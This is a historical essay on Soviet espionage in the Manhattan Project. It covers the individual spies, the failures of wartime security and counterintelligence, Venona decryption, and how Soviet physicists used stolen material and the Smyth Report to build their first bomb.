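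But Carr found no sign that Seborer counted as scientific staff, so the laboratory's rules limited him to the information his job required. He would have known little about the physics of the explosion or how to make fissile material. Carr thinks Seborer's information was about as valuable as Greenglass's.

The two sides read a 1956 exchange very differently. The FBI had suggested that Seborer could have worked out how the bomb functioned. Ralph Carlisle Smith, who had worked at the laboratory during the war, replied that someone with only limited knowledge of nuclear physics could have deduced the basic idea of implosion from information in Seborer's division. Carr points out that knowing the basic idea is very different from understanding the design as thoroughly as Fuchs did. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) also concludes that Seborer had only a limited view of the project.

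Carr's argument is stronger than the New York Times's, because nobody has found a record of what Seborer delivered. Klehr and Haynes themselves wrote in 2019 that they knew only that he "provided something." But Carr may be too confident about what Seborer could not have learned. Greenglass, a soldier in the same division, got around the same rules. Carr also writes that Seborer would have known nothing about enriching uranium, although he calls Seborer's time at Oak Ridge "a complete mystery."

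### George Koval at Oak Ridge and Dayton

George Koval was a chemist who spied for the GRU at Oak Ridge and then at Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *George Koval*, he was an Iowa native trained by the US Army, so he could easily pass for an ordinary American soldier. He died in Moscow in January 2006, at 92, and Russia publicly recognized his spying the following year.

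Klehr and Haynes describe Koval's information as mostly about plutonium production and polonium initiators, the devices that supply neutrons to start the chain reaction. The Los Alamos spies would have had less direct knowledge of how the project produced plutonium and polonium. Koval may therefore have been more useful to Moscow than his modest fame suggests, but this is hard to judge without his reports.

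When FBI agents searched Adams's hotel room in October 1944, they found notes that referred to the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Klehr and Haynes think the notes could have come from either Koval or Seborer.

### Sources without names

The Department of Energy lists several other sources whom it could not identify. QUANTUM supplied information on gaseous diffusion in the summer of 1943. MAR, a physicist, began reporting that year and moved to Hanford in October. An Englishman called ERIC also passed on details of atomic research in 1943. Soviet officers never identified the stranger who had left papers at their New York consulate.

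The department relied on books published no later than 2002, and researchers have had Vassiliev's notes since 2009, so some of these names may have been identified by now. Researchers have identified another source on the list, FOGEL, as Russell McNutt, an engineer at Kellex, the contractor for the diffusion plant. Julius Rosenberg had recruited McNutt, so he had another link to the bomb project besides Greenglass, whom the Joint Committee's staff had believed to be the only one.

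Any count of the spies is therefore a minimum. In April 1951 the Joint Committee's staff named three people with access to atomic secrets who had definitely passed them on: Fuchs, May and Greenglass. The list omitted Hall, whom the FBI had questioned the month before, and Seborer, who was still working for the Navy. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) counts four spies at Los Alamos alone.

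## Why the secrecy rules did not stop the spies

By 1944 the Army's rules covered almost every step a spy would have to take, from getting hired to carrying papers off the site. The table compares six people who got past them. The delay is the time between each person's first known disclosure and when Western authorities had his name as a suspected spy.

| Spy | Job | How cleared | First approach | Channel | Active | Identified | Delay | Penalty |
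|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist, New York and Los Alamos | British assurance | Fuchs himself | GRU officers, then Harry Gold | 1941–49 | August 1949 | 8 years | 14 years; served about 9 |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist, Los Alamos | Routine check | Hall himself | Saville Sax, then Lona Cohen | 1944–45 | By early 1950 | About 5 years | None |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist, Los Alamos | Routine check; hid Communist ties | His wife and brother-in-law | Julius Rosenberg and Harry Gold | 1944–45 | June 1950 | 5½ years | 15 years; served 9½ |
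| Allan Nunn May | Physicist, Montreal | British project | Soviet intelligence | Soviet officer in Montreal | 1945 | September 1945 | 7 months | 10 years |
| Clarence Hiskey | Chemist, Columbia and Chicago | Hired despite reports of communism | Unknown | Arthur Adams | 1942–44 | 1944 | About 2 years | None for spying |
| Oscar Seborer | Army technician, Los Alamos | Routine check | Unknown | Unknown | Mid-1940s | November 1955 | About 10 years | None; left the country |

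The starting date for Fuchs comes from a Soviet military intelligence cable of August 10, 1941. Benson says it refers to renewed contact with Fuchs in Britain and to what Fuchs had said about early work on a bomb. The cable predates both the 1942 date prosecutors used and the September 1941 date in some later accounts. Hiskey's two years run from March 1942, when he told an old college friend about the work. Seborer's delay is a rough estimate based on his time at Los Alamos, because nobody has found a record of his first delivery. The table omits George Koval and Bruno Pontecorvo because the dates of their first disclosures are uncertain.

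Investigators found only Hiskey before the war ended, and they did it by following him. The other five were exposed by Soviet mistakes or by people close to Soviet intelligence: decrypted cables for Fuchs and Hall, a courier's confession for Greenglass, a defector for May, and an informant in the American Communist Party for Seborer. One mistake was sending the same courier, Gold, to both Fuchs and Greenglass. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert Lamphere's Interview*, recorded in 1994, the FBI agent who supervised the search for Gold called that "almost impossible to understand" and was sure that Moscow had ordered it.

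The National Counterintelligence Center writes that project agents learned of the spying at Los Alamos in the late summer of 1945. Fuchs stayed there until the following June, so if they did learn of it, they did not learn who was responsible. The military's codebreaking agency, AFSA (1950), wrote in an internal memo that he was identified in August 1949, the month of the first Soviet atomic test.

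### What each control did

Compartmentalization worked on most of the workforce. A worker at the electromagnetic plant, who had heard only a false account of what the plant made, had little to give away. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy staff estimated that a few hundred people knew anything vital. But the need-to-know rule gave people access according to their jobs, regardless of their loyalty, so it entitled Fuchs to the diffusion plant's figures and the Los Alamos machine shop to the lens-mold sketches.

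Managers also had to keep making exceptions. In December 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, suggested that more senior people should be exempt from compartmentalization, because the lack of exchange was delaying work on the bomb. Project leaders asked Groves or his district engineer for permission when the work required something that the written agreements between sites did not cover. Leo Szilard, who hated the policy, thought it failed even as security because "significant matters gradually leak through anyway." Edward Condon, a physicist, decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful to the war effort back at Westinghouse.

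The Army had limited the vital secrets to a few hundred people, which made it practical to investigate them all thoroughly, but it did not. Officials instead spread their effort over the whole workforce and, in Fuchs's case, relied on another government's vetting.

Background checks missed the Communist ties of Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass. Officials knew about Hiskey's and Oppenheimer's ties and accepted the risk, though they did watch Oppenheimer. Boris Pash, the counterintelligence officer who had doubted Oppenheimer in June 1943, proposed giving him two bodyguards who would supposedly protect him from Axis agents but would also keep a check on him. Army agents did accompany Oppenheimer, Compton and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi almost continuously.

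Oppenheimer added to the suspicion himself. In August 1943 he told Pash that a friend on the University of California staff was passing information from Berkeley laboratory employees to Soviet representatives, but he refused to name the friend. He named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of romance languages, after Groves ordered him to, and the university soon dismissed Chevalier. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets. Investigators looking for people with a visible Communist past had good reason to study Oppenheimer and his friends, but not Fuchs, because the British had vouched for him and he had no known politics.

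The isolation of Los Alamos made spying slower and riskier, but a spy needed only a few hours outside the fence every few months. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass passed on information about ten times between October 1944 and the autumn of 1945. They did so on home leave, on a visit to a sister, during a wife's trip for a wedding anniversary, and at meetings with couriers in Santa Fe and Albuquerque. The Army had approved most of the travel, and the reasons the men gave for it were usually true. Censors read the mail, but Hall still used it to ask Sax for a meeting.

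Security officers had more success against careless talk. Aftergood, citing the project's internal history, reports that they handled more than 1,500 cases in which secret information reached unauthorized people, about 200 cases of suspected sabotage and about 100 of suspected espionage. They also conducted over 1,000 general investigations of subversion and took corrective action on more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling secret material. Most leaks seem to have been accidental, and an employee who caused one usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

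In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons comparing the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God, and agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Late that year a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State, and the Office of Censorship had the item withdrawn before many people saw it. A diligent reader can find and trace public leaks like these, but a spy tries to leave nothing to find. The Army's 1,500 leak cases therefore show that it worked hard on leaks, but they are poor evidence of how well it was doing against spies.

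By the end of 1944, Fuchs had given Gold reports on the diffusion plant and Hall had delivered his first report on Los Alamos. In a part of the Army's internal history written that year, its historians acknowledged that Army agents had detected attempts at espionage, but wrongly believed that quick action had prevented "the passing of any substantial amount of Project information." They praised the agents' disguises, including that of a man who had worked as a hotel clerk for over two years. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the Department of Energy accidentally withheld the page when it released the rest of the history, and published it only after someone noticed the gap.

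Batvinis (2014), in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says*, reposted a New York Times article that dates the Army's security report to December 1945, though the page may be older than the finished report. If the Army still stood by the page that December, it did so three months after Igor Gouzenko defected with papers that exposed May.

### What the system was meant to prevent

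The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in his book on nuclear secrecy that project security had three main aims: to stop Germany and Japan from spying, to stop allies such as the Soviet Union from spying, and to hide the project from politicians and the public while keeping its own scientists from seeing the whole of it. By his account, the Army failed to stop spying by allies but broadly achieved the other two aims. Groves argued at congressional hearings after the war that his security staff had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal people.

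Groves had practical reasons to worry about Congress, which could cut off the money or investigate how he had spent it. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan who had heard rumors of waste, refused to approve the War Department's request without more information and insisted on inspecting the sites. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, enlisted another congressman to help calm Engel down. Stimson and Groves then arranged a guided tour of Oak Ridge for five members of the House in May. Fuchs gave Gold his first report from Los Alamos that same February, while senior officials were dealing with Engel.

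The rules' success against Germany and Japan is also less impressive than it looks. The Department of Energy says Germany tried to build a large spy network in the United States, but that most of its spies were quickly caught and none penetrated the project. Many of the project's scientists had fled Hitler, so Germany could expect few volunteers among them. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had thousands of sympathizers in the United States and Britain, and some of them already had clearances.

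The Army did investigate Soviet spying. It broke up the Berkeley contacts and followed Hiskey, in both cases starting with a known Communist who led its agents to other people. That method did not work against Hall, who found a Soviet officer on his own, or Greenglass, whose family recruited him.

The need for scarce talent also kept Groves from applying a strict loyalty test. That need explains Oppenheimer's clearance better than Fuchs's, because few people could have replaced Oppenheimer, while Kellex could have managed without Fuchs's calculations, according to Manson Benedict.

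### The FBI and the Army

According to *The Counter Intelligence Corps During World War II*, the Delimitations Agreement of 1939 divided counterintelligence among the FBI, Army intelligence and Navy intelligence. A revision in February 1942 gave the Army responsibility for its own civilian employees and much of the munitions industry. The Army therefore became responsible for counterintelligence in the bomb project, although the FBI kept watching Soviet officials and the Communist Party.

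Groves wanted as few people as possible to know what the security officers were protecting, so he in effect compartmentalized counterintelligence as well. John Lansdale, who ran the project's counterintelligence, had one officer in each of the Army's regional commands report directly to him, bypassing that officer's own superiors. When the War Department reorganized its domestic counterintelligence at the start of 1944, Groves moved Lansdale's unit into the Manhattan District to keep control of it.

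The two agencies were rivals, but they shared information. Lansdale's staff passed FBI material to Army agents in the field, and the agencies worked on the Berkeley and Chicago cases in turn. The main problem was that each had information the other could have used. The FBI held the German police list with Fuchs's name on it, and the Army had done the surveillance that was later needed for the case against Hiskey.

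A single agency might have handled both matters better. It would have had a harder time with Hall and Greenglass, because neither the Army nor the FBI seems to have had a lead on them during the war.

### Venona

The Army began collecting Soviet diplomatic telegrams in 1939, but nobody studied them until February 1, 1943, when Gene Grabeel started the Venona project at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking center in Virginia.

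Soviet clerks encrypted each message twice. They first replaced words and phrases with number groups from a codebook. Then they added random numbers to those groups, taken from a one-time pad, a set of pages of which only the sender and the receiver had copies. Nobody can break this system if each page is used only once. But the Soviet center that produced the pads had reused some of the pages. When two messages share a page, subtracting one from the other cancels the random numbers:

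(code A + pad) − (code B + pad) = code A − code B

The result is unreadable but no longer random. Messages repeat common words and openings, so an analyst can guess part of one message and test whether the guess produces readable text in the other.

Richard Hallock, an archaeologist serving in the Army, found the first weakness in Soviet encryption in the autumn of 1943, while working on messages about trade. In November 1944 Cecil Phillips and his colleagues broke into the system that Soviet state security used, but this removed only the random numbers added to the coded messages. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, then had to work out a codebook that nobody at Arlington Hall had seen. On December 20, 1946, he read part of a two-year-old message that listed leading scientists on the bomb project.

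How much the analysts could read depended on how many pad pages the Soviet center had repeated. They eventually read 49 percent of the messages that state security's New York station sent to Moscow in 1944, but only 15 percent of those from 1943 and 1.8 percent of those from 1942. They never broke the system that probably carried military intelligence's spy reports from Washington. Fuchs and Hall are so well known partly because both reported through New York in 1944. A source who worked for military intelligence, as Koval did, was much less likely to appear in the messages the analysts could read.

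The messages mostly used cover names, so investigators had to match the names to real people. To identify Fuchs, whose cover name was first REST and then CHARLES, they compared what a series of messages from June to November 1944 revealed about the spy's work and movements with what they knew of Fuchs's. Hall was easier to identify because one cable gave his real name.

A decrypted description could also fit the wrong man. One early decryption seemed to describe ANTENNA as a 25-year-old Communist in New York who had studied at Cooper Union, a college there, and worked for the Army Signal Corps. Another message gave his wife's name as Ethel. Joseph Weichbrod matched every point, including his wife's name, and the FBI settled on him for a time before it established that ANTENNA was Julius Rosenberg. A later decryption of the first message showed that it was a request to recruit Alfred Sarant,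 whom ANTENNA had suggested.

In a February 1956 memo quoted in The Nation's *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, the FBI's Alan Belmont listed legal problems besides hearsay. The messages were full of gaps, their translations might change radically, and prosecutors would need the codebreakers to testify about who the cover names referred to. He also wanted to keep the Soviet Union from learning how much the United States could read.

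The article, which is skeptical of many claims based on Venona, treats secrecy as a cover story for weak evidence. That goes too far, since Belmont gave both reasons. But in Hall's case evidence probably did matter more, because the AFSA memo of August 1950 gives only the lack of other evidence as the reason he and Sax were still free. Moscow also knew about the codebreaking by then, though its agents could not get the old messages back. It could learn about Venona from William Weisband, the Soviet spy at Arlington Hall, and from Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and Soviet agent who received regular summaries of the translations in Washington from 1949 to 1951.

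### Whether anyone could have prevented it

The Department of Energy's historians think it "highly unlikely" that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out of the project. They point to the size of the Soviet network and the number of American sympathizers, and add that most of the spies volunteered out of conviction.

The last point is too broad, since only Fuchs and Hall in the table clearly volunteered. But they were also the two best-placed spies at Los Alamos, and volunteers are hard to catch because they do not have to wait for a Soviet officer, whom the FBI may be watching, to recruit them. A project that hired so many people so quickly was almost certain to employ a few who would volunteer to spy.

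Still, officials made specific mistakes that they could have avoided:

- Groves accepted Britain's word on Fuchs without asking what the British knew about him.
- The project hired Hiskey although his former professors had told Army investigators that he was a Communist.
- Nobody followed up Fuchs's name in the German list of 1945 or in the notebook that Canadian investigators found in 1946.
- The FBI had Gold within reach before it ever heard of Fuchs's courier. He and an associate, Abraham Brothman, lied to a grand jury and were believed. Lamphere told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the agents on that case "didn't do as good a job as they should have done."

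The later mistakes probably mattered less. If the FBI had gotten Gold to confess or noticed Fuchs's name in 1946, it could have ended Fuchs's spying at Harwell and kept his hydrogen-bomb design from reaching Moscow in 1948. But Fuchs had already handed over the description of the Trinity bomb in June 1945.

Questioning Britain's assurance was the only missed step that came early enough to protect that design, and even a full answer might not have kept Fuchs out. Groves might have dismissed the Gestapo report as the British had, since he had cleared Oppenheimer despite a much worse file. But he needed Fuchs less than he needed Oppenheimer. If Groves had turned Fuchs away, Moscow would still have had spies at Los Alamos, but it would have had to rely mainly on Hall, who knew one part of the work well, and on Greenglass, who understood much less.

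## How Soviet physicists used the stolen material

Soviet spies began reporting on the bomb in 1941, but their reports had little effect on Soviet work until after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had physicists who could understand the material, but it had very little uranium, and its leaders doubted for years that the bomb was worth the cost. After August 1945 Stalin gave the physicists almost anything they asked for. They then copied the American design while the government built the mines, reactors and chemical plants, which spies could not supply.

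### The warnings of 1941 and 1942

Soviet physicists had studied fission since its discovery. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need only a fairly small amount of fissile material. They relied on a paper Rudolf Peierls had published in a Cambridge journal, the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*. Peierls had used the same paper for the 1940 memorandum that started the British project, and he later brought Fuchs into that project. Germany invaded before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their result, and most Soviet nuclear physicists moved to other war work.

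In September 1941 a source in London told Soviet state security about a September 16 British government meeting where officials heard that an atomic bomb could be ready in two years. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg 2001) identifies the source as Donald Maclean. Holloway names John Cairncross, another of the Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge. Cairncross is more likely, because he was private secretary to Lord Hankey, who chaired the meeting.

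The following month Moscow received the findings of Britain's MAUD Committee, whose physicists had concluded that a bomb was feasible. Vannevar Bush briefed Roosevelt on the same findings that October. By March 10, 1942, Beria's commissariat had prepared a letter to Stalin that described the British work and mentioned secret research in the United States, France and Germany. Roosevelt approved the Army's program that month, and Groves did not take command until September. The Soviet government therefore had warning of the Allied effort before the Manhattan Project was fully organized.

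The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov worked out without help from spies that there was a secret program. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. When Flerov noticed that American, British and German journals had stopped publishing on fission, he concluded that scientists in those countries were working on a weapon. Other physicists and officials ignored his letters, so in 1942 he wrote to Stalin. The New York Review of Books dates this letter to April, while Shamberg puts it in the middle of the year.

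Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran scientific intelligence for state security, drew the same conclusion from the journals and told his officers abroad to find out where the research was taking place. Western physicists had kept their results from their rivals by withholding their papers, but this also revealed that they had something to hide.

Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the reports from London and other intelligence about German work. Högselius and Klüppelberg argue in *Bomb Geographies* that the secret reports made the Kremlin take more interest in its own physicists, because people had assumed that nobody could build an atomic bomb in the foreseeable future. On September 28, 1942, during the Battle of Stalingrad, Stalin's war cabinet ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report by April on whether a bomb was possible.

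### Kurchatov's reviews

The government chose Igor Kurchatov, a 40-year-old physicist from Leningrad, to lead the work. Officials showed him the British material that autumn. According to Holloway, Kurchatov thought very good physicists had written it and had made the bomb look much more feasible than he had expected. On November 27 he advised Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister then responsible for the project, to expand the work greatly and set up a special committee to run it. Stalin created such a committee almost three years later.

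Kurchatov reviewed more of the intelligence in 1943 for Mikhail Pervukhin, the official who supervised the project from day to day. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes his judgment that the material let Soviet physicists "bypass many very labor-intensive phases of working out the problem." The British preference for gaseous diffusion surprised Soviet physicists, who had expected centrifuges to be the better way to separate uranium-235 and now had to take diffusion seriously.

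He was also excited by what the material suggested about plutonium. On March 22 he wrote Pervukhin a note by hand, in a single copy, about the element, which he called "eka-osmium." He reasoned that if it behaved like uranium-235, the Soviet Union could make it in a reactor and build a bomb from it without first separating uranium-235.

Kurchatov could not test the idea, because no Soviet laboratory could yet make plutonium. He asked for intelligence on what American laboratories had learned about it, and that summer he reviewed more than 200 American documents on plutonium and uranium. He repeatedly assessed what Soviet intelligence had delivered and asked for what was missing. Some of the technical questions that Harry Gold put to Fuchs may have come from Soviet physicists in this way.

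Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research and raised ideas in seminars, and his colleagues then did their own experiments and calculations. Some thought another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. He later shared some of the material with Khariton, who became the bomb's chief designer. But many participants learned how much had come from spies only when the history became public around the end of the Soviet era.

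This secrecy protected the spies, but it made the project depend heavily on Kurchatov's judgment. He had to assess work in every branch of the subject, including some that his colleagues knew better. Groves's compartmentalization had a similar drawback.

### Little urgency before Hiroshima

Kurchatov's wartime project was tiny. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists what he had to start with, including a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments. In April 1944 his Moscow laboratory employed 74 people, 25 of them scientists.

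The Soviet project also kept missing its targets. Officials reported in a February 1943 progress table, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, that the device for separating uranium-235, due by January 1, existed only as a draft. In April 1943 Kurchatov asked Pervukhin to get the physicist Veniamin Kelman out of the army, which did not release him until December 1945.

Beria's fear of a trick was part of the reason. According to Shamberg, Stalin also thought the early reports might be meant to draw scarce resources away from the war. Kovalchuk and colleagues say Beria treated the intelligence "with the utmost care," but they are writing about their own institute's history and emphasize how well scientists, spies and leaders worked together. Beria may have handled the reports carefully while still doubting them, but the support he and Stalin provided suggests they did not consider the bomb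 urgent.

They had reasons for this apart from distrust. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival, and Kurchatov himself doubted that anyone could finish a bomb in time to use it against Germany. The country also had too little uranium for a large reactor, so additional scientists could have done little beyond calculations and small experiments.

In a letter to Beria on September 29, 1944, which the Wilson Center has published in English, Kurchatov complained that the foreign effort was enormous but the Soviet work remained "completely unsatisfactory," especially in raw materials and isotope separation. He had spent a month studying about 3,000 pages of new intelligence, which may have included the papers that Soviet military intelligence had recently received from Arthur Adams. In December Beria took over the project from Molotov, and it began to move faster.

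Even so, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people in May 1945. Fuchs handed over his description of the plutonium bomb the next month, and intelligence reports gave July 10 as the date of the American test, six days too early. Stalin still did not order a crash program. Holloway thinks Stalin knew about the bomb in some detail but did not understand how much it would change his position until the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

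On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a new Special Committee, which could give orders to any ministry. He also created a directorate to run the laboratories and factories, and put Beria in charge of all foreign intelligence on the bomb. A new office under Beria translated and processed the stolen papers. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

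### The decision to copy

Kurchatov and Khariton decided to copy the American plutonium bomb, though they could have designed their own. Khariton told Holloway that they were under pressure to work quickly and already had information about that design. Political leaders who distrusted scientists also had an obvious reason to prefer a design that had already worked. Holloway says the copy was probably not exact, because reproducing every detail would have cost more than adapting the design to Soviet manufacturing.

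Soviet physicists would have built the simpler gun-type bomb if highly enriched uranium had been available, but Soviet plants produced none until 1951. The intelligence on implosion therefore mattered more to the Soviet Union than it would have to a country with plenty of enriched uranium.

The most useful warning in the stolen material was Fuchs's report that spontaneous fission ruled out a gun-type plutonium bomb. Flerov and Petrzhak had found spontaneous fission in uranium, but Soviet physicists had no plutonium in which to measure it.

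Khariton's team still checked everything Fuchs had sent. Hall's reports came from the same laboratory as Fuchs's, so only Soviet calculations and experiments could show whether the physics was right. The designers also had to work out how to make explosive lenses with Soviet materials and equipment.

Beria made his own checks on the scientists. When a physicist showed him a piece of plutonium, Beria asked how he could know that it was plutonium. After the 1949 test, he drove to see Mikhail Meshcheryakov, who had watched an American test at Bikini in 1946, and asked whether the explosion looked the same. The New York Review of Books reports that Stalin and Beria had a list ready of the scientists they would arrest if the tests failed. Holloway has heard a version of this story, but nobody has found the list and he does not believe it existed. He still thinks the story is good evidence of how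 the scientists felt.

Khariton's designers were also developing their own bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in September 1951. It was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful. Designers who could only follow American instructions could not have improved the design so much within two years. They probably tested the copy first because it was the safer choice.

The hydrogen bomb shows why such checks were worthwhile. In 1948 the Soviet government gave Fuchs's hydrogen-bomb material to a group led by Zeldovich, but not to a second group under the physicist Igor Tamm. Tamm's group found that the design Zeldovich's group was pursuing would not work. Andrei Sakharov, a member of Tamm's group, then proposed a better design, which the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

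### The Smyth Report

The Soviet physicists also had an American account that anyone could buy. On August 11, 1945, the US government released the official technical history of the Manhattan Project, written by the physicist Henry Smyth and usually called the Smyth Report. Groves approved it partly to make clear what project workers could discuss and what they still had to keep secret. He expected journalists and former employees to reveal more without that guidance.

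The Smyth Report described the main methods of producing fissile material and the industrial effort behind them. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin argues that Soviet managers could use it as a general guide to isotope separation and a checklist of problems to solve. They could also infer which methods had worked from the attention Smyth gave them. But the report left out implosion, so Soviet designers still needed the spies' information on the bomb itself.

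The Smyth Report was more practical than stolen papers because managers could give it to anyone. Kurchatov had to hide the intelligence he received even from senior physicists, but he did not have to explain how he had obtained a published book. A Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies in Russian in early 1946. Thousands of engineers who knew nothing about atomic energy could learn the basics from it before they started work on the reactors and plants.

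The first version of the Smyth Report included a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The American publisher's edition left the sentence out to hide the effect, but the Russian translation included it. This suggests that the translators had compared the two versions and that the deletion had drawn their attention to the effect.

Soviet intelligence also sought more information from Niels Bohr. A Soviet physicist questioned him in Copenhagen in late 1945. The Moscow Times describes a report to Stalin in which Kurchatov evaluated Bohr's answers. Bohr seems to have told the physicist little that Smyth had not already published.

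### Uranium, reactors and plutonium

In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would find enough uranium. It had opened a mine in Central Asia in 1943, but in April 1945 the mines there had only 565 workers, and donkeys carried the ore down mountain paths. In May 1945 Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, had gone to Germany to look for uranium and found about 100 tons of its compounds. Kurchatov thought this had saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor.

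Most of the uranium mined after that came from Eastern Europe, especially East Germany. By Shamberg's figures, the region supplied 978.5 tons in 1949, while the main Soviet mining enterprise produced 200.3 tons. Spies had told Moscow how valuable uranium was and that the Americans were trying to control the supply, but the Soviet Union got its ore because its army occupied part of Germany and its government could put huge numbers of people to work in mines.

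The ore then had to be refined into very pure uranium metal, and the reactor also needed very pure graphite. The Moscow factory that made the graphite had to change its process and replace all its equipment. Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist who had worked on the German project, helped the Soviet Union produce the uranium metal. He was one of about 300 German specialists and skilled workers in the Soviet Union by the end of 1948. The government kept them away from bomb design but used their experience in uranium processing and isotope separation.

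Kurchatov's team studied uranium blocks in an army tent, then assembled, measured and took apart four partial models of their first reactor. The fifth assembly produced a chain reaction on December 25, 1946. A much larger reactor in the Urals began making plutonium in 1948. Chemists had to learn how to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel by scaling up laboratory work on tiny samples. The extraction plant opened in December 1948, and the plant for making metal bomb parts opened in February 1949.

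| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First chain reaction | December 1942 | December 1946 |
| First large plutonium reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 |
| First bomb test | July 1945 | August 1949 |

The United States and the Soviet Union each took about 32 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first test, even though the Soviets had a description of the bomb from the start. This suggests that plutonium production set the pace. The intelligence could still have been useful, since the Soviets were working in a country ruined by war.

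Kurchatov had first promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss the date. Holloway says that problems with the plutonium reactor shut it down for a year. The shutdown was probably shorter, since the reactor started in June 1948 and the project had enough plutonium by the middle of 1949. Soviet engineers still had to solve the problems at their own plant.

### Tacit knowledge

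The engineers may have needed some knowledge that they could not get from stolen documents. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue this in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job or working beside someone who can already do it. Tacit knowledge includes a machinist's feel for a material and a designer's sense of which simplifications in a calculation are safe.

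MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building a bomb takes more than explicit knowledge. If it didn't, later countries should have found it much easier than the United States did, but most took at least as long. The Soviet Union needed four years after 1945 despite Fuchs's reports. Britain took from 1947 to 1952, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The two sociologists also interviewed American weapons designers, who stressed judgment built up over years of practice. They conclude that if everyone stopped designing bombs and the experienced people died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented," and anyone who wanted them again would have to redo much of the original work.

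The Soviet timetable is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build an industry, which would have taken years even if every engineer had started with all the necessary skills. Britain's program was much smaller than the American one, so its slow progress could have had causes other than missing know-how.

The Soviet use of German specialists suggests that the stolen material was not enough by itself. The Soviet government brought in Germans who had made uranium metal, and it gave one of them, Nikolaus Riehl, its highest civilian honor after the 1949 test. Khariton's team also had to repeat much of the work behind Fuchs's description of the bomb before they could trust it.

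The Soviet bomb worked on its first test, although nobody from Los Alamos had come to help build it. Soviet physicists had a strong tradition of nuclear research from before the war, and they could develop many of the practical skills themselves while they waited for the plutonium.

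## How much time espionage saved the Soviet program

Most people who have estimated the effect think spying brought the first Soviet test forward by one to two years. American officials were already saying this in 1950, and the figure has hardly changed, although historians have since learned a great deal about the Soviet project. But all the estimates are judgments, and some later ones rely on earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

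### The published estimates

Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave one of the earliest estimates in an American magazine interview, which the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) summarized. Georgii Flerov, the physicist who had written to Stalin in 1942, gave his estimate to a visiting author in 1989, according to an account in Salon. The table lists these two estimates with four others.

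| Who | Date | Estimate | Whose spying | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean | November 1950 | One to two years | Fuchs | None given |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy staff | April 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass | Comparison with the American project |
| Georgii Flerov | 1989 | One or two years at most | Spies in general | His memory of the Soviet project |
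| David Holloway | 1994 | A Soviet bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence | Sources on the American bomb | "Best estimates," after work with Soviet documents and interviews |
| Department of Energy | 2002 or later | At least 12 to 18 months | Spies in the Manhattan Project | Books by Holloway and others |
| Michael Gordin | 2009 | Perhaps no time, but much less uncertainty | Spies in general | American and Soviet records |

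Klehr and Haynes say the spies saved the Soviet Union much time and money, but give no figure. The Federation of American Scientists mentions a saving of about two years, "according to some estimates," but doesn't say whose estimates they are.

Dean did not explain his figure. He said that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it."

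The Joint Committee's staff reasoned that if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would have been at least 18 months further along by 1951. Uranium was one of their examples. The Americans had built three plants to separate uranium-235, each using a different process, and gaseous diffusion had proved far better than the other two. Fuchs had told Moscow about diffusion, so the Soviets could have avoided the less successful methods.

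The Soviets do not seem to have taken that shortcut. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every path. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so Fuchs's reports on diffusion probably did little to bring forward the 1949 test, though they may have helped with later bombs.

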